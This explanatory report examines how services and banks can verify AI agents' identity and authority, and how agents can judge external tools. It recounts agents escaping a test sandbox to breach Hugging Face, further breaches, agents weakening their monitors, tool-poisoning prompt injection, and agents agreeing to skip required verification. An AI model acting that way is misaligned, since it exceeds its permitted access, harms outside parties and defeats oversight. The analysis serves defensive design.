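A signed mandate also doesn't show whether the facts the user approved were true. If the user signs a Cart Mandate containing a fraudster's account number, the signature is valid and the payment matches the mandate. The mandate may then count against the user, because it looks like informed consent. Advance authorization is even weaker, because a program can check that €84 is under €100 but can't reliably check that a payment is for "the electricity bill" unless the mandate includes the supplier's account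 number or another identifier that the bank can verify.

A signature from the supplier would help more with this fraud. If the electricity company signed its bills, and the bank could link the signing key to the company, the altered account number would invalidate the signature.

### Authority that exists for one action

In most of these designs, the agent holds a right before it proposes the action. He and Yu (2026), in *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure*, reverse the order and create the authority only after a recorded decision, an approach they call proof-derived authorization. Their prototype manages cloud computers. To shut down one server, it works roughly as follows:

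1. The agent proposes the shutdown. It has no right to carry it out.
2. The system collects the relevant facts itself, such as whether the server still handles traffic and which other systems need it. It writes a record of the action, the facts, the policy, the risk and the broadest right that an approval could create.
3. Several evaluators examine the same record. The prototype has seven, which include policy checks, a simulation and a link to a human reviewer. A high-risk action needs four approvals from at least three kinds of evaluator, and for protected servers some evaluators have a veto.
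4. If enough of them approve, a broker issues a temporary credential for that action on that server, typically valid for five minutes. It checks the traffic again just before the shutdown.
5. The system stores the whole sequence, including refusals, so that an auditor can re-examine the decision.

He and Yu call the record in step 2 a "Justification Proof". An auditor can use it to see which facts the decision relied on, but it is not a mathematical proof that the action is right. If those facts were out of date, the record preserves the wrong facts.

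In a test on 10,000 artificial requests, the prototype blocked or escalated all 2,400 that were unsafe. A simpler system, which checked each request against policy but then let the agent act with its standing rights, allowed 336 of them. An approval in the prototype covered one resource, whereas the standing rights covered 450 on average. The decision took 58 milliseconds on average and 171 at the 99th percentile, a short delay for an operation that could take a service offline.

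The researchers also tested the design with parts removed one at a time. With a single evaluator instead of the group, 61 of 200 malformed evaluations would have led to an approval. Without the temporary credential, the agent could exploit an approval in all 300 cases where it switched to another action or target, or acted too late. The second result supports issuing a right for one exact action, which Rich Authorization Requests also allow.

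The perfect score is less impressive because He and Yu built the system, wrote the requests and chose the kinds of failure. The test shows that the software enforces its rules in situations they had foreseen, and they make no broader claim. They report that all 2,000 emergency requests went through, but they don't give a rate of wrong refusals for the 7,600 legitimate requests. Their explanation of the 336 failures is also hard to follow. They attribute them to outdated or missing information, but the simpler system refused none of the 300 cases in which the agent departed from its approval, and those cases would account for most of the failures if He and Yu counted the same cases both times.

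For the €84 payment, a bank could have one evaluator compare the account number with those used in earlier payments. That evaluator would need its own source for the number because evaluators, like reviewing models, can share blind spots, as He and Yu acknowledge.

### Why the checks weaken between organisations

South's 2025 paper for the OpenID Foundation concludes that existing standards work well when an agent stays inside a single trust domain and works while the user is present. For example, a company's assistant might query the customer database, update a project plan and search internal documents. The same login provider covers all three systems, and the same administrators set the rules and can cancel the assistant's access.

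South contrasts this with a financial adviser's agent that collects data from a bank, an investment platform and a credit agency. No login provider covers all three, so the investment platform must decide whether to believe a claim about authority that the user granted at the bank. A SPIFFE certificate may not help, because it is useful only if the platform trusts whoever controls the machines where the agent runs. The paper is a review by identity specialists with no measurements, but these reasons follow from how the standards work.

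One way to check an agent's identity and authority across organisations is identity chaining. The agent presents its token to its own organisation's server and receives a signed statement for the other organisation's server, which exchanges the statement for its own token. The new token still identifies both the user and the agent. This requires the two servers to trust each other already, so a bank, for example, must still decide whether to trust an unfamiliar bookkeeping company.

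In *A Trust and Authentication Framework for Cross-Domain Agent-to-Agent Communications*, King, Ramdhany and Liu (2026) point out that two agents using the same protocol may still belong to different trust domains, because policy and control define a domain. They propose a gateway at each border to check the chain of delegation and exchange tokens. If the two sides use different protocols, the gateway also has to preserve what the delegation meant. South describes gateways that replace a detailed agent token with the simple key that an older service expects. The agent can then connect, but the older service again can't tell it from anyone else who has the key.

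Two further problems remain even where organisations trust each other. The first is that standard tokens represent one user, but some agents serve a group. South gives the example of a finance director's agent that answers questions in a shared chat. The agent can read salaries because the director can, and it may reveal them to everyone in the chat. A safe answer would use only information that every member may see, but no common standard yet provides for that. The second problem is privacy. If an agent presents the same identifier everywhere, services can combine their records into a profile of its user. Cryptographic methods can let an agent prove it has permission without revealing its identity, but South says fitting them into existing identity standards is still a significant challenge.

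Several of the specifications are also unfinished:

| Specification | Purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Token exchange; Rich Authorization Requests; the main OAuth method for proof of possession | Delegation, detailed rights, protection of stolen tokens | Published IETF standards |
| Identity chaining | Carrying identity to another organisation | Approved and awaiting publication in June 2026 |
| Transaction tokens | Protecting a request inside one organisation | Draft 11, of 30 July 2026; the working group had agreed on it by November but not yet submitted it for approval |
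| Raut's extension | Transaction tokens for agents | Individual draft of May 2026, due to expire on 23 November 2026 |
| The framework by King and colleagues | Trust between agents of different organisations | Individual draft of March 2026, due to expire on 16 September 2026 |

*OAuth Chaining/TxnTok Impl Status* (2026), an IETF report on working software for identity chaining and transaction tokens, is the source for the status of identity chaining. Individual drafts have no formal standing at the IETF and expire after six months unless renewed or replaced. SPIFFE, macaroons and AP2 were developed outside the IETF.

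In a February 2026 NIST paper, Booth and colleagues asked whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last for only one task, and how to bind it to the person who approves the agent's actions. They proposed to start with the easier case, agents inside companies, and to leave external agents from untrusted sources for later. The first phase therefore does not cover a private customer's agent that pays a bill through a bank. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the description of an Identiverse conference session, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. In November, NCCoE, the NIST centre that runs the project, still listed it as collecting comments on the web page *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence").

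### What the bank can establish about the €84

Suppose the bank has adopted the finished standards, and the user has approved the agent through the bank's own login page.

| | What the bank can verify | What the credentials leave open |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | It holds the right key and is the client that the user approved | Whether the email deceived it, and what it aims to do |
| The user | Someone with the user's login approved this agent or signed this payment | Whether the user checked the account number |
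| The payment | The amount, account number, recipient and time match the token | Whether the user owes €84, and whether the account belongs to the electricity company |

The bank can narrow the last gap with information that doesn't come from the agent. Its records may show that the user has paid the same company every month at a different account. It can also ask the receiving bank who holds the new account. Since October 2025, EU rules have required banks in the euro area to compare the payee's name with the account holder's name before a transfer, and to warn the payer if they don't match. The fraudster left the supplier's correct name on the bill, so this comparison would probably expose the fraud, unless the fraudster had opened an account in a very similar name.

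If the bank returns the warning only to the agent, the agent may treat it as an obstacle and confirm the payment anyway. The bank can avoid this by holding the payment and asking the user in the bank's app whether to proceed, with both names on the screen.

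## What can a service do about agents it did not invite?

The bank could check so much because the user had approved the agent on the bank's own login page and the agent had its own credential. Many agents arrive at a website without such approval or a credential of their own. Suppose the user distrusts the emailed bill, gives the agent their password for the electricity company's customer portal and asks it to look up the account number there. This would defeat the fraud, because the fraudster changed the email and not the portal. But the portal's terms may forbid automated access, and the electricity company has no record of this agent.

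### Two separate permissions

The user decides who may act for them, while the electricity company decides who may use its computers and on what conditions. An agent can have either permission without the other:

| | The service permits the agent | The service does not |
|---|---|---|
| The user permits the agent | It pays through the bank after the user has approved it there | It logs in to the portal against the portal's terms |
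| The user does not | It is registered with the electricity company but asks for a stranger's bill | It logs in with a stolen password |

US courts have already dealt with software that had the user's permission but not the service's. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a company collected data from Facebook with its users' consent and continued after Facebook told it to stop. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, compared the company to someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe deposit box and walks into the bank with a shotgun. The bank can refuse to let him in even though he has his friend's permission.

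### How a site recognises an agent

A service can enforce a rule about agents only if it can tell that a visitor is one. The oldest method relies on the name a program declares. Every mainstream browser sends a line of text called a user-agent string, which names the program making the request, and an agent can put its own name there. Many sites also use a file called robots.txt to ask named programs to stay away from certain pages. Declared names are used almost everywhere, but they don't prove what a program is, because any program can send the string of an ordinary browser. The method therefore mostly excludes agents that give their real names, and a site may still admit one that poses as Chrome.

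Behavioural detection checks how fast a visitor clicks, how the pointer moves, which network the requests come from, and sometimes whether the visitor can solve a puzzle. Large shops, banks and ticket sellers use it routinely. It estimates the probability that the visitor is a program, but it doesn't reveal who runs the program or whether the customer approved it. It can wrongly exclude people who use a screen reader or hide their network address for privacy. Customers can also lose their accounts because of what an agent did for them, as users of the Doubao phone found. An agent in the user's own browser is harder to detect because it uses the user's usual computer, network and login.

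Web Bot Auth replaces the declared name with a signature. For an agent that reads the electricity portal, it would work like this:

1. The agent's operator creates a pair of cryptographic keys and publishes the public one at a fixed web address.
2. The agent signs each request with the private key. The signature covers at least the name of the site and the times between which it is valid, and the request can also state where to find the public key.
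3. The portal, or a company that filters its traffic, fetches the public key and checks the signature.
4. The portal applies its own rules for that operator, for example letting its agents read bills but not change bank details.

A valid signature proves that someone with the operator's private key signed a recent request to this site. It doesn't identify the customer, show that the customer agreed, or establish that the operator is honest. The minimum signature doesn't cover the request's contents, so it gives less protection than a token tied to one payment.

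Web Bot Auth can wrongly exclude small developers whose keys no site recognises. It also works poorly for agents that run on the user's computer, because anyone who takes the software apart could extract a private key shipped inside it. The operator's servers would have to produce the signatures instead.

Several large companies have adopted request signing. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent began signing its requests in 2025, and Cloudflare and Amazon's cloud division can check signatures for the sites they protect. These examples don't show how many agents sign. A site that refused all unsigned requests would also refuse nearly every human visitor, so signatures are currently useful mainly for admitting agents that a site already wants.

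### Amazon and Perplexity

An agent's developer has little reason to identify the agent to a site that will then block it. This was part of the dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, an AI company whose browser, Comet, has an Assistant that can shop for the user. According to the appeals court, as quoted in *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026), the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating Amazon's site.

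Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products were not authorized to use Amazon's store. According to *Tool or Intruder* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block Comet's Assistant.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, accusing it of computer fraud for failing to disclose when Comet was shopping on a person's behalf, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025). Amazon also argued that the Assistant created security risks and that Perplexity had ignored repeated requests to stop. Perplexity called the suit a "bald attempt" to keep Comet out because agents "don't have eyeballs to see the pervasive advertising" in the store, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI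 shopping tools*. Both arguments may be right, since a shop can have a real security concern and also want to protect its advertising income.

The main law at issue was the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which prohibits accessing a computer without authorization. On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary ban while the case continues. MediaPost's *Judge Bans Perplexity Shopping Agent From Amazon* quotes her finding that Perplexity entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". She treated the two permissions as separate and held that Amazon was likely to win because it had not authorized the access.

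The Ninth Circuit lifted the ban on 4 August, holding that Perplexity probably hadn't "accessed" Amazon's computers. It didn't hold that the user's permission is enough. According to *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), the court reasoned that the law applies to a person who gains access, that the Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", and that the user operates it from the user's own computer. The judges therefore distinguished the case from *Power Ventures*. They also worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary customers criminally liable for using an agent.

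The ruling covers access under this law and a similar California law, on the facts then before the court. The judges expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds, such as tort (civil liability for harm), and said Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. Eric Goldman, whose comments accompany McCarthy's analysis, asks how the ruling affects customers. If they are the ones who gain access, Amazon might pursue them instead of Perplexity.

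Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, but the court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (MediaPost, 2026). *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon then filed an amended complaint that relied on contract law and accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted.

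The case is still open. At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about the conduct of Perplexity's own employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). By 1 December, the judge had dismissed part of the amended suit but let the claims about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). The appeals court's reasoning depended on the user's own computer contacting Amazon, so a court could reach a different result if Perplexity's servers made the contact instead.

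A service can block an agent without first winning in court. On 20 September, Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's new assistant, after Meta declined a request to remove Amazon from it. Customers saw a message saying that an unauthorized agent was breaching conditions they had agreed to. Amazon told reporters that Muse didn't identify itself while browsing, so Amazon must have had another way to recognise it.

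Amazon also said that Muse appeared to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta had said at launch that Muse can use a password from secure storage without seeing it. Both statements could be true, and Amazon can't determine from its side of the connection how Muse handles credentials.

### Open access or gatekeeping

Amazon's spokesperson compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which she said should operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison is fair when an agent's company runs a business on top of someone else's, since a restaurant can refuse to work with a delivery company. It fits less well when a customer uses software to do what they could do by hand, because it would be odd for a restaurant to tell diners which phone they may order from.

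EFF, a digital rights group that supported Perplexity in court, argues that users operate the tool. If a dominant shop can choose its customers' agents, it can favour its own and exclude those that compare prices elsewhere or ignore its advertisements. The Ninth Circuit gave this concern some weight when it wrote that a ban "would impair consumer choice".

A rule that blocks unfamiliar software to protect customers can also leave them more exposed to fraud. In the electricity bill example, if the portal blocks the agent, the agent has to fall back on the email, which is less reliable than the portal.

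A service can't admit everyone with a valid login, because an agent that logs in with the user's password looks much like a thief who stole it, and thousands of agents checking prices every minute can overload a site built for people. Goldman sees no easy answer. He accepts that operators need a legally backed power to keep out hostile traffic, but he expects them to claim more of it than they need. He also warns that if every site sets its own conditions, people may break them without knowing.

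EU payment law already divides the decision about access among the customer, the bank and a regulator. Under the second Payment Services Directive, a bank must let a payment company start a payment from a customer's online account if the customer agrees and a regulator has licensed the company. The company must identify itself to the bank, which can refuse access for justified reasons connected with fraud. The directive doesn't cover online shops or electricity portals, and a licence would be a heavy burden for someone who writes an agent for personal use.

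Even where no such law applies, a service can base its rules on the risk of an action instead of on who made the agent. The electricity portal could let any agent with a customer's login read bills, at a reasonable rate of requests, and ask the customer to use their phone to confirm any change of bank details. This would address many of Amazon's security objections, but not its commercial ones.

### Agents that broke in

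Comet's Assistant at least had its user's permission, but in 2026 several AI laboratories disclosed that their agents had entered outside systems without the owners' consent.

The best documented case is an intrusion at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents escaped from an isolated environment during tests of their hacking ability. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets on Hugging Face's production system. They gained administrator-level control of one cluster of servers, obtained production credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had tampered with its public models and datasets.

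None of the parties had authorized this:

- OpenAI had told its agents to solve hacking exercises inside the test environment, and its controls were meant to keep them off the public internet.
- The agents logged in to accounts of Hugging Face users, whose credentials were exposed online. Leaving a credential in public is careless, but it doesn't give a stranger permission to use it.
- Hugging Face lets account holders publish datasets. That permission doesn't extend to its production servers.

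Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous agent system had attacked it, but it did not know whose system it was. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, told Hugging Face on 20 July, and disclosed its role publicly the next day. Hugging Face learned who was responsible a week after the intrusion ended. It had already gone to the police by then, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

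OpenAI could have responded faster to some early signals, as it concedes. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June about agents probing its internal network, and the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July, OpenAI found that agents had taken over an internal service. It closed that route and resumed the tests on 7 July, but agents reached the internet by another route the next day. In May, agents in an unrelated training run had also used exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face.

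Some services waited far longer for news. The TechRadar opinion article gives delays for three other cases, though they measure different things:

| Developer | What its agent did | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Compromised parts of Hugging Face | 7 days from the end of the intrusion until OpenAI told Hugging Face |
| OpenAI | Breached the Medicare portal of Services Australia, a government agency | 84 days from the breach until OpenAI told Australia |
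| Google | Breached three companies in May | About four months until Google confirmed it |
| Anthropic | Sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police | 72 days until anyone detected it |

The article calls the Medicare case a breach but gives no details of what the agent reached or whose account it used, so the case is better evidence about slow notification than about the harm done. Its author counts roughly 30 disclosed cases from four laboratories between July and October, about half of which affected an outside party. His own tally is over 80, but he doesn't show how he reached it, and he co-founded a security company.

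### What a service can find out for itself

These delays mean that a service can't wait for a developer to report a misbehaving agent. The service can itself check whether a credential is circulating in public, whether an account is acting as it usually does, and whether the account's owner has a right to perform the operation. According to OpenAI, an agent found 14 of the credentials in a public dataset on Hugging Face's own platform. A regular search of public datasets for the platform's credentials might have found them first, allowing Hugging Face to cancel them.

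Hugging Face's other defences worked better. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company first detected the intrusion through a language model that sorts its security records and looks for related signals. Analysis agents then went through more than 17,000 recorded events. In hours instead of days, they reconstructed what the attacker had done and which credentials it had touched, and separated real damage from decoys. The intrusion ran over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

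The difficulty of judging intentions also complicated the investigation. Hugging Face first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't tell an incident responder submitting attack records from an attacker. The company then ran GLM-5.2, an openly available model, on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials from leaving its systems again.

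A service's own records are better evidence than the agent's account because the agent writes that account itself. A declared purpose proves little for the same reason. TechRadar adds that agents have weakened their own monitors in the past. Even an honest and complete record on the developer's side covers only what the agent requested, while the service can see what each request changed.

The service's records have limits too. Hugging Face could establish what had happened on its servers, but it had to learn from OpenAI which model was behind it and that the agents were looking for answers to a test. The two companies' accounts largely agreed. Fortune (2026) reports that a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's later analysis concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was mapping out what it could do.

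A service also needs to keep its records long enough to still have them when it learns of a breach. TechRadar gives 90 days as a typical retention period. A service with that policy that is notified 84 days after a breach has six days before it loses its records of the breach. If the notification comes after four months, the records have been gone for about a month. Keeping login and permission logs for a year would solve this, though it costs money and means holding personal data for longer.

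### What official guidance covers

In mid-October, NIST and two other US agencies published guidance telling laboratories to notify affected outside parties and revoke the credentials under their own control after an incident. TechRadar points out that the affected service must still cancel any access the agent obtained there and search for anything the agent left behind. The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or test advanced agents, and none of the victims was training or testing the agent that reached it.

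The first phase of NIST's work on agent identity has a similar gap, because it excludes external agents from untrusted sources. There was no sign by November that this had changed, and TechRadar reports that NIST plans to extend the October guidance to agentic systems only in future phases. For now, NIST has no identity guidance written for an electricity company that finds an unknown agent in its portal.

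## How can an agent decide whether to trust an external system?

An unknown agent in a customer portal is a risk to the electricity company, but the agent is taking a risk too. It goes to the portal to find the right account number, and a fraudster who can alter an email can also build a copy of the portal or publish a tool server under the company's name. Before the agent relies on what it finds, it needs answers to four separate questions:

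| Question | How the answer could be no | Evidence that helps |
|---|---|---|
| Is the system the one it claims to be? | A fraudster runs a copy of the portal | A certificate for the portal's known address |
| Is its software unchanged since somebody checked it? | An update adds code that copies customers' data | A fingerprint of the approved version |
| Is its description of itself accurate? | A tool described as "read bills" also changes bank details | A comparison of the description with the code |
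| Are the data it returns true and free of hostile instructions? | The genuine portal shows an account number that an intruder has changed | A source that the intruder can't alter |

A genuine portal can return false data, and a fraudster's copy can describe its tools quite accurately.

### What mutual TLS proves

TLS is the protocol that secures web addresses beginning with "https". In mutual TLS, both sides present certificates. When the agent connects to the portal, this happens:

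1. The portal sends a certificate, in which a certificate authority states that a particular public key belongs to a particular domain name.
2. The agent's software checks the authority's signature, the expiry date, and whether the domain name is the one it meant to reach.
3. The portal proves that it holds the matching private key.
4. The agent sends its own certificate and proves that it holds its own key.

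Only step 4 is specific to mutual TLS, and it protects the portal. The agent learns no more about the portal than it would from ordinary TLS.

RAND's *Requiring Strong Authentication, Signed Data Exchange, and Integrity Checks* recommends mutual TLS for connections between models and tools, which stops third parties from reading or changing data on the way. But a certificate only ties a key to a domain name. It doesn't show who built the system, what code it runs or who authorised its deployment (Zou, Guo and colleagues, *InterSAGE*, 2026). A fraudster can also get a valid certificate for their own domain, such as the company's name with "billing" added. The agent therefore needs the portal's domain name from a source other than the suspicious email, such as the user's contract.

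Many MCP servers don't use TLS because they are programs on the user's own computer. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) notes that these servers run under the user's identity and can access the user's files. An agent using one depends on the downloaded package being genuine.

### Tool descriptions that mislead or change

A model chooses a tool by its name and description and normally can't see its code. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (2026) warns that tools can have confusingly similar names, and an agent may prefer a malicious one because its description seems more relevant. In tool poisoning, the description also contains instructions meant for the model.

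Many misleading descriptions involve no attacker. A developer may change the code without updating the description, or leave something out of it. One study describes a weather tool that also stores the cities people ask about and reports each query to an analytics service. This may be harmless, but the description doesn't disclose it to the model or the user.

A tool's description can also be accurate when the user approves the tool and become false later. Engineers call this a rug pull when someone does it deliberately. According to *MCP-38* (2026), the operator may replace the description, alter the code behind an unchanged description, or move the server to another address. The server may also start to use a compromised software library. *ChainWatch* (2026) adds that an MCP client has no built-in way to detect that a server has changed a tool's definition, so the user's earlier approval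 still applies.

### How common these problems are

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, compared descriptions with code for 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers written in Python. They used a language model to check each tool twice, once with a prompt about whether the description and code were consistent and once with a prompt about whether they were inconsistent, because a question's wording can affect a model's answer. If the two answers differed, they used a further prompt to decide between them.

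The description didn't match the code in 1,907 tools (9.93%), and 775 servers (35%) had at least one such tool. For example, one tool was described as providing weather forecasts but looked up exchange rates. In about a third of the mismatches, the description included a function that the code didn't have. About a quarter involved undeclared side effects, such as changing files or sending data elsewhere. Another 11.3% of the tools had no description.

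The researchers checked 200 mismatches and 200 matches by hand, and overturned eight of the mismatches and five of the matches. Since matches were far more numerous, the true total would be about 2,200 if those error rates held for the whole sample.

*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) covers the whole official MCP registry as of August 2026, with 21,643 servers, and compares successive versions of the 8,900 that had more than one. Of these, 40.6% had changed "silently", meaning that a description or destination changed while the identifiers stayed the same. In 370 cases (4.2%), the server moved to a different host under the same name. Kraishan expects that most of these moves were routine, but neither the registry nor an installed client can distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

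The 40.6% figure is less alarming than it sounds, because it counts any rewording of a server's registry entry as a silent change. But it leaves out changes to the definitions of individual tools, which are the text that models read, because the registry doesn't record them.

Kraishan also scanned the code of 14,353 servers for tool poisoning and found none, which gives an upper bound of 0.027% on the share of servers affected. That bound is probably too low, because the scanner recovered tool definitions from only 4,238 of 13,051 code repositories. The same calculation for 4,238 gives about 0.09%. The scanner would also miss disguised instructions.

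*Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) cites an earlier study of 1,899 servers that found poisoning in 5.5%. Kraishan warns that such differences may come from the detectors as much as from the servers. In a labelled sample of the census's own alarms, only 56% were correct. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) identified six suspicious descriptions in the registry mcp.so, four of which were demonstrations. Overt poisoning therefore seems much rarer than ordinary inaccuracy.

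Over four rounds in July 2026, Padilla contacted live servers instead of reading their code. He confirmed 640 servers on the public internet and tested 414 of them, which were not a random sample. Of those tested, 91.8% didn't use OAuth. A public weather service may not need a login, but a customer portal needs one to show each customer only their own bills. He also found 68 reportable vulnerabilities. These matter to the agent because an attacker who gets control of a genuine server can return false data under a valid certificate. Of 464 servers confirmed in one round, 41.6% had disappeared three days later, so an agent often can't rely on a long history with a server.

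### Registries, signatures, pinned versions and reputation

Several safeguards could help the agent choose a server, but each requires it to trust somebody else:

| Safeguard | What it establishes | Who must be trusted |
|---|---|---|
| Registry entry | Somebody published a server under this name | The registry's operator, to check publishers and their servers |
| Signed tool description | The holder of a certain key approved this text, and nobody has altered it since | The signer, and whoever confirms whose key it is |
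| Signed agent card | The same, for another agent's account of its skills and address | The signer, and whoever confirms whose key it is |
| Pinned version | The package or description is the same as when the user approved it | Whoever reviewed that version, and the client that compares them |
| Reputation score | Earlier users or auditors were satisfied | The raters, and whoever calculates the score |

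No single operator could vet every tool. *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (2026) describes a collection of more than 1.3 million tool specifications from 17 marketplaces. A registry can still screen its own entries, and Shi and colleagues want registries to compare each tool's description with its code before listing it. Ordinary security scanners are a poor substitute, since the two MCP scanners Shi and colleagues tested flagged only 50 and 21 of 197 confirmed mismatches between description and code.

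Screening at entry also becomes outdated when a system changes. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) cites a study of more than 90,000 skills for Amazon's Alexa assistant, which found that vetting was weak and that the software behind skills had changed after approval.

Zou and colleagues propose a signed credential for every tool an agent offers, tied to that agent's identity so that another agent can't reuse it. An agent could still advertise skills it doesn't have, despite their claim that it couldn't, because a developer who forgot to update a description would sign it in good faith. They report no tests of the design.

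The same limit applies to agent cards. In the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which lets agents hand tasks to one another, an agent publishes a card that lists its skills and how to reach it. Zou and colleagues regard these cards as self-declared. The publisher can sign a card so that the user's agent can detect later tampering, but a fraudster can sign one too. The signature helps only if the agent already knows which key belongs to the electricity company.

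Pinning protects better against change. When the user approves a server, the client stores a fingerprint of its package, address and tool descriptions, and stops if any of them later changes. Kraishan recommends that clients pin addresses and packages now, and that registries record tool definitions and require fresh consent when a server moves. Pinning locks the code of a program on the user's computer, but the operator of a remote server can still change its code while keeping the same address and descriptions, unless hardware attestation covers the code.

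Pinning also delays security fixes until someone approves them, and frequent approvals cause fatigue. Among servers whose registry entries changed, the median time between changed versions was one day.

The ratings users can see are a poor guide to a server's security. Kraishan found almost no correlation between a server's GitHub stars and the number of weaknesses in it. Serious findings were least common in the most popular tenth of servers (7.5%) and most common in the second-lowest tenth (18.6%), with no clear order in between. A better score based on past behaviour would still fail against a rug pull, because the operator behaves well until people depend on the server.

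### What the agent should disclose

Any of these checks can fail, so the agent should give even an approved system as little as possible.

An agent's credentials should each work for only one recipient, because some servers pass them on. Kraishan's scanner flagged 98 servers whose code appears to pass a caller's credential to another service, and a manual check of such findings confirmed 79% of them.

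An agent should also share only the personal data a task needs. To show a bill, the portal may need a customer number and a postcode, but not a date of birth or a bank statement, even if the tool's input form has fields for them. A program outside the model should remove fields the task doesn't need, or ask the user about them.

An agent should never supply a password merely because a page, email or tool requests it. A password manager can restrict each password to the exact domain for which the user saved it, so a copy of the site at another address won't receive it.

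### Trust negotiation between strangers

Sometimes each side wants proof from the other before it reveals anything. *Automated Trust Negotiation* (Winsborough, Seamons and Jones, 2000) describes a method for this. Each side holds credentials, which are statements about it signed by somebody else, and gives each credential its own disclosure policy. The two sides can then start with the harmless credentials and work towards the sensitive ones, whereas a single policy for all credentials could leave each side waiting for the other to begin.

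Suppose that the user has just moved house and the €84 bill comes from a new supplier, so there is no saved account number. The two sides hold these credentials:

| Holder | Credential | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|
| Portal | Supply licence, signed by the energy regulator | Anyone |
| Portal | Company's account number, signed by its bank | People who live at an address it supplies |
| Agent | User's proof of residence, signed by the city | Licensed energy suppliers |
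| Agent | User's proof of income, signed by an employer | Banks |

The exchange could go like this:

1. The agent asks for the account number to which customers should pay their bills.
2. The portal asks for proof that the user lives at an address it supplies.
3. The agent holds that proof back and asks whether the portal belongs to a licensed supplier.
4. The portal sends its licence and proves that it holds the private key the licence refers to.
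5. The agent's software checks the regulator's signature and the company's name, then sends the proof of residence.
6. The portal checks the proof and sends the account number with its bank's signature.

The proof of income never leaves the agent. A fraudster's portal fails at step 4 because it can copy the licence but doesn't have the key. It could try to relay messages to and from the real portal, so the proof that the portal holds the key also has to be tied to the connection. The fraudster still learns from step 3 that the agent probably holds a proof of residence. Winsborough and colleagues acknowledge that requests can leak information this way.

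Under the cautious, or parsimonious, strategy, each side waits for a request before sending credentials, while under the eager strategy each side sends every credential as soon as its policy allows. In a worked example where a manufacturer books a shipment, the eager strategy took six stages and the parsimonious one eight, and both disclosed the same seven credentials. The parsimonious strategy therefore reduces disclosure only when a party holds credentials that the other side doesn't need. *PRUNES* (2000) presents another strategy that reveals no irrelevant credentials, though in the worst case the communication grows with the square of the number of credentials.

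Automated trust negotiation can't establish that something is absent. If the agent required a portal with no record of fraud, a dishonest portal would withhold that record. *Towards Practical Automated Trust Negotiation* (Winsborough and Li) criticised early designs for unrealistic assumptions about how people write and store credentials. The first prototype, which used the eager strategy, didn't yet check that a party owned the key in its credentials.

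Nobody seems to have published a test of this stepwise method with language-model agents. *AI Agents with Decentralized Identifiers and Verifiable Credentials* (Rodriguez Garzon, Vaziry and colleagues, 2025) reports the nearest experiment, in which agents had to exchange credentials and verify each other before doing anything else, in some runs over A2A. Software tools did the cryptography, but the models managed the procedure from written instructions. In more than 800 runs with models from the GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o families, many attempts failed. GPT-4.1 nearly always completed two of the three procedures but had a low completion rate in the other.

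Agents forgot data they had already received, or misspelled a field in a credential, which invalidated its signature. In one of 800 runs, an agent failed to prove its identity, and the two agents agreed, contrary to their instructions, that checking only one side was enough. That lapse was rare, but nobody was trying to cause it. The models are old, and newer ones would probably make fewer copying errors. Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues plan to move the exchange into ordinary code, which would remove most of these failures regardless of the model.

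### Who sets the agent's trust rules

An agent can't rely only on its model to decide whether to trust an external system, because that system can deceive the model. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) cites a test in which 72.8% of tool-poisoning attacks succeeded against OpenAI's o1-mini, and attributes this to the model's skill at following instructions. Newer models may resist better, but a server's text can still influence any model that reads it. The list of approved servers, the accepted signers and the limits on disclosure should therefore be kept in the host application or a gateway, where that text can't change them.

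In a company, administrators can write the rules about which signers an agent should trust. Few private users could judge this themselves, so most will keep the host application's defaults, much as people accept the certificate authorities that their browser's maker has chosen. This gives the application's maker considerable power, and a maker that sells its own tools has a reason to favour them. Users should at least be able to see and change the list of trusted signers.

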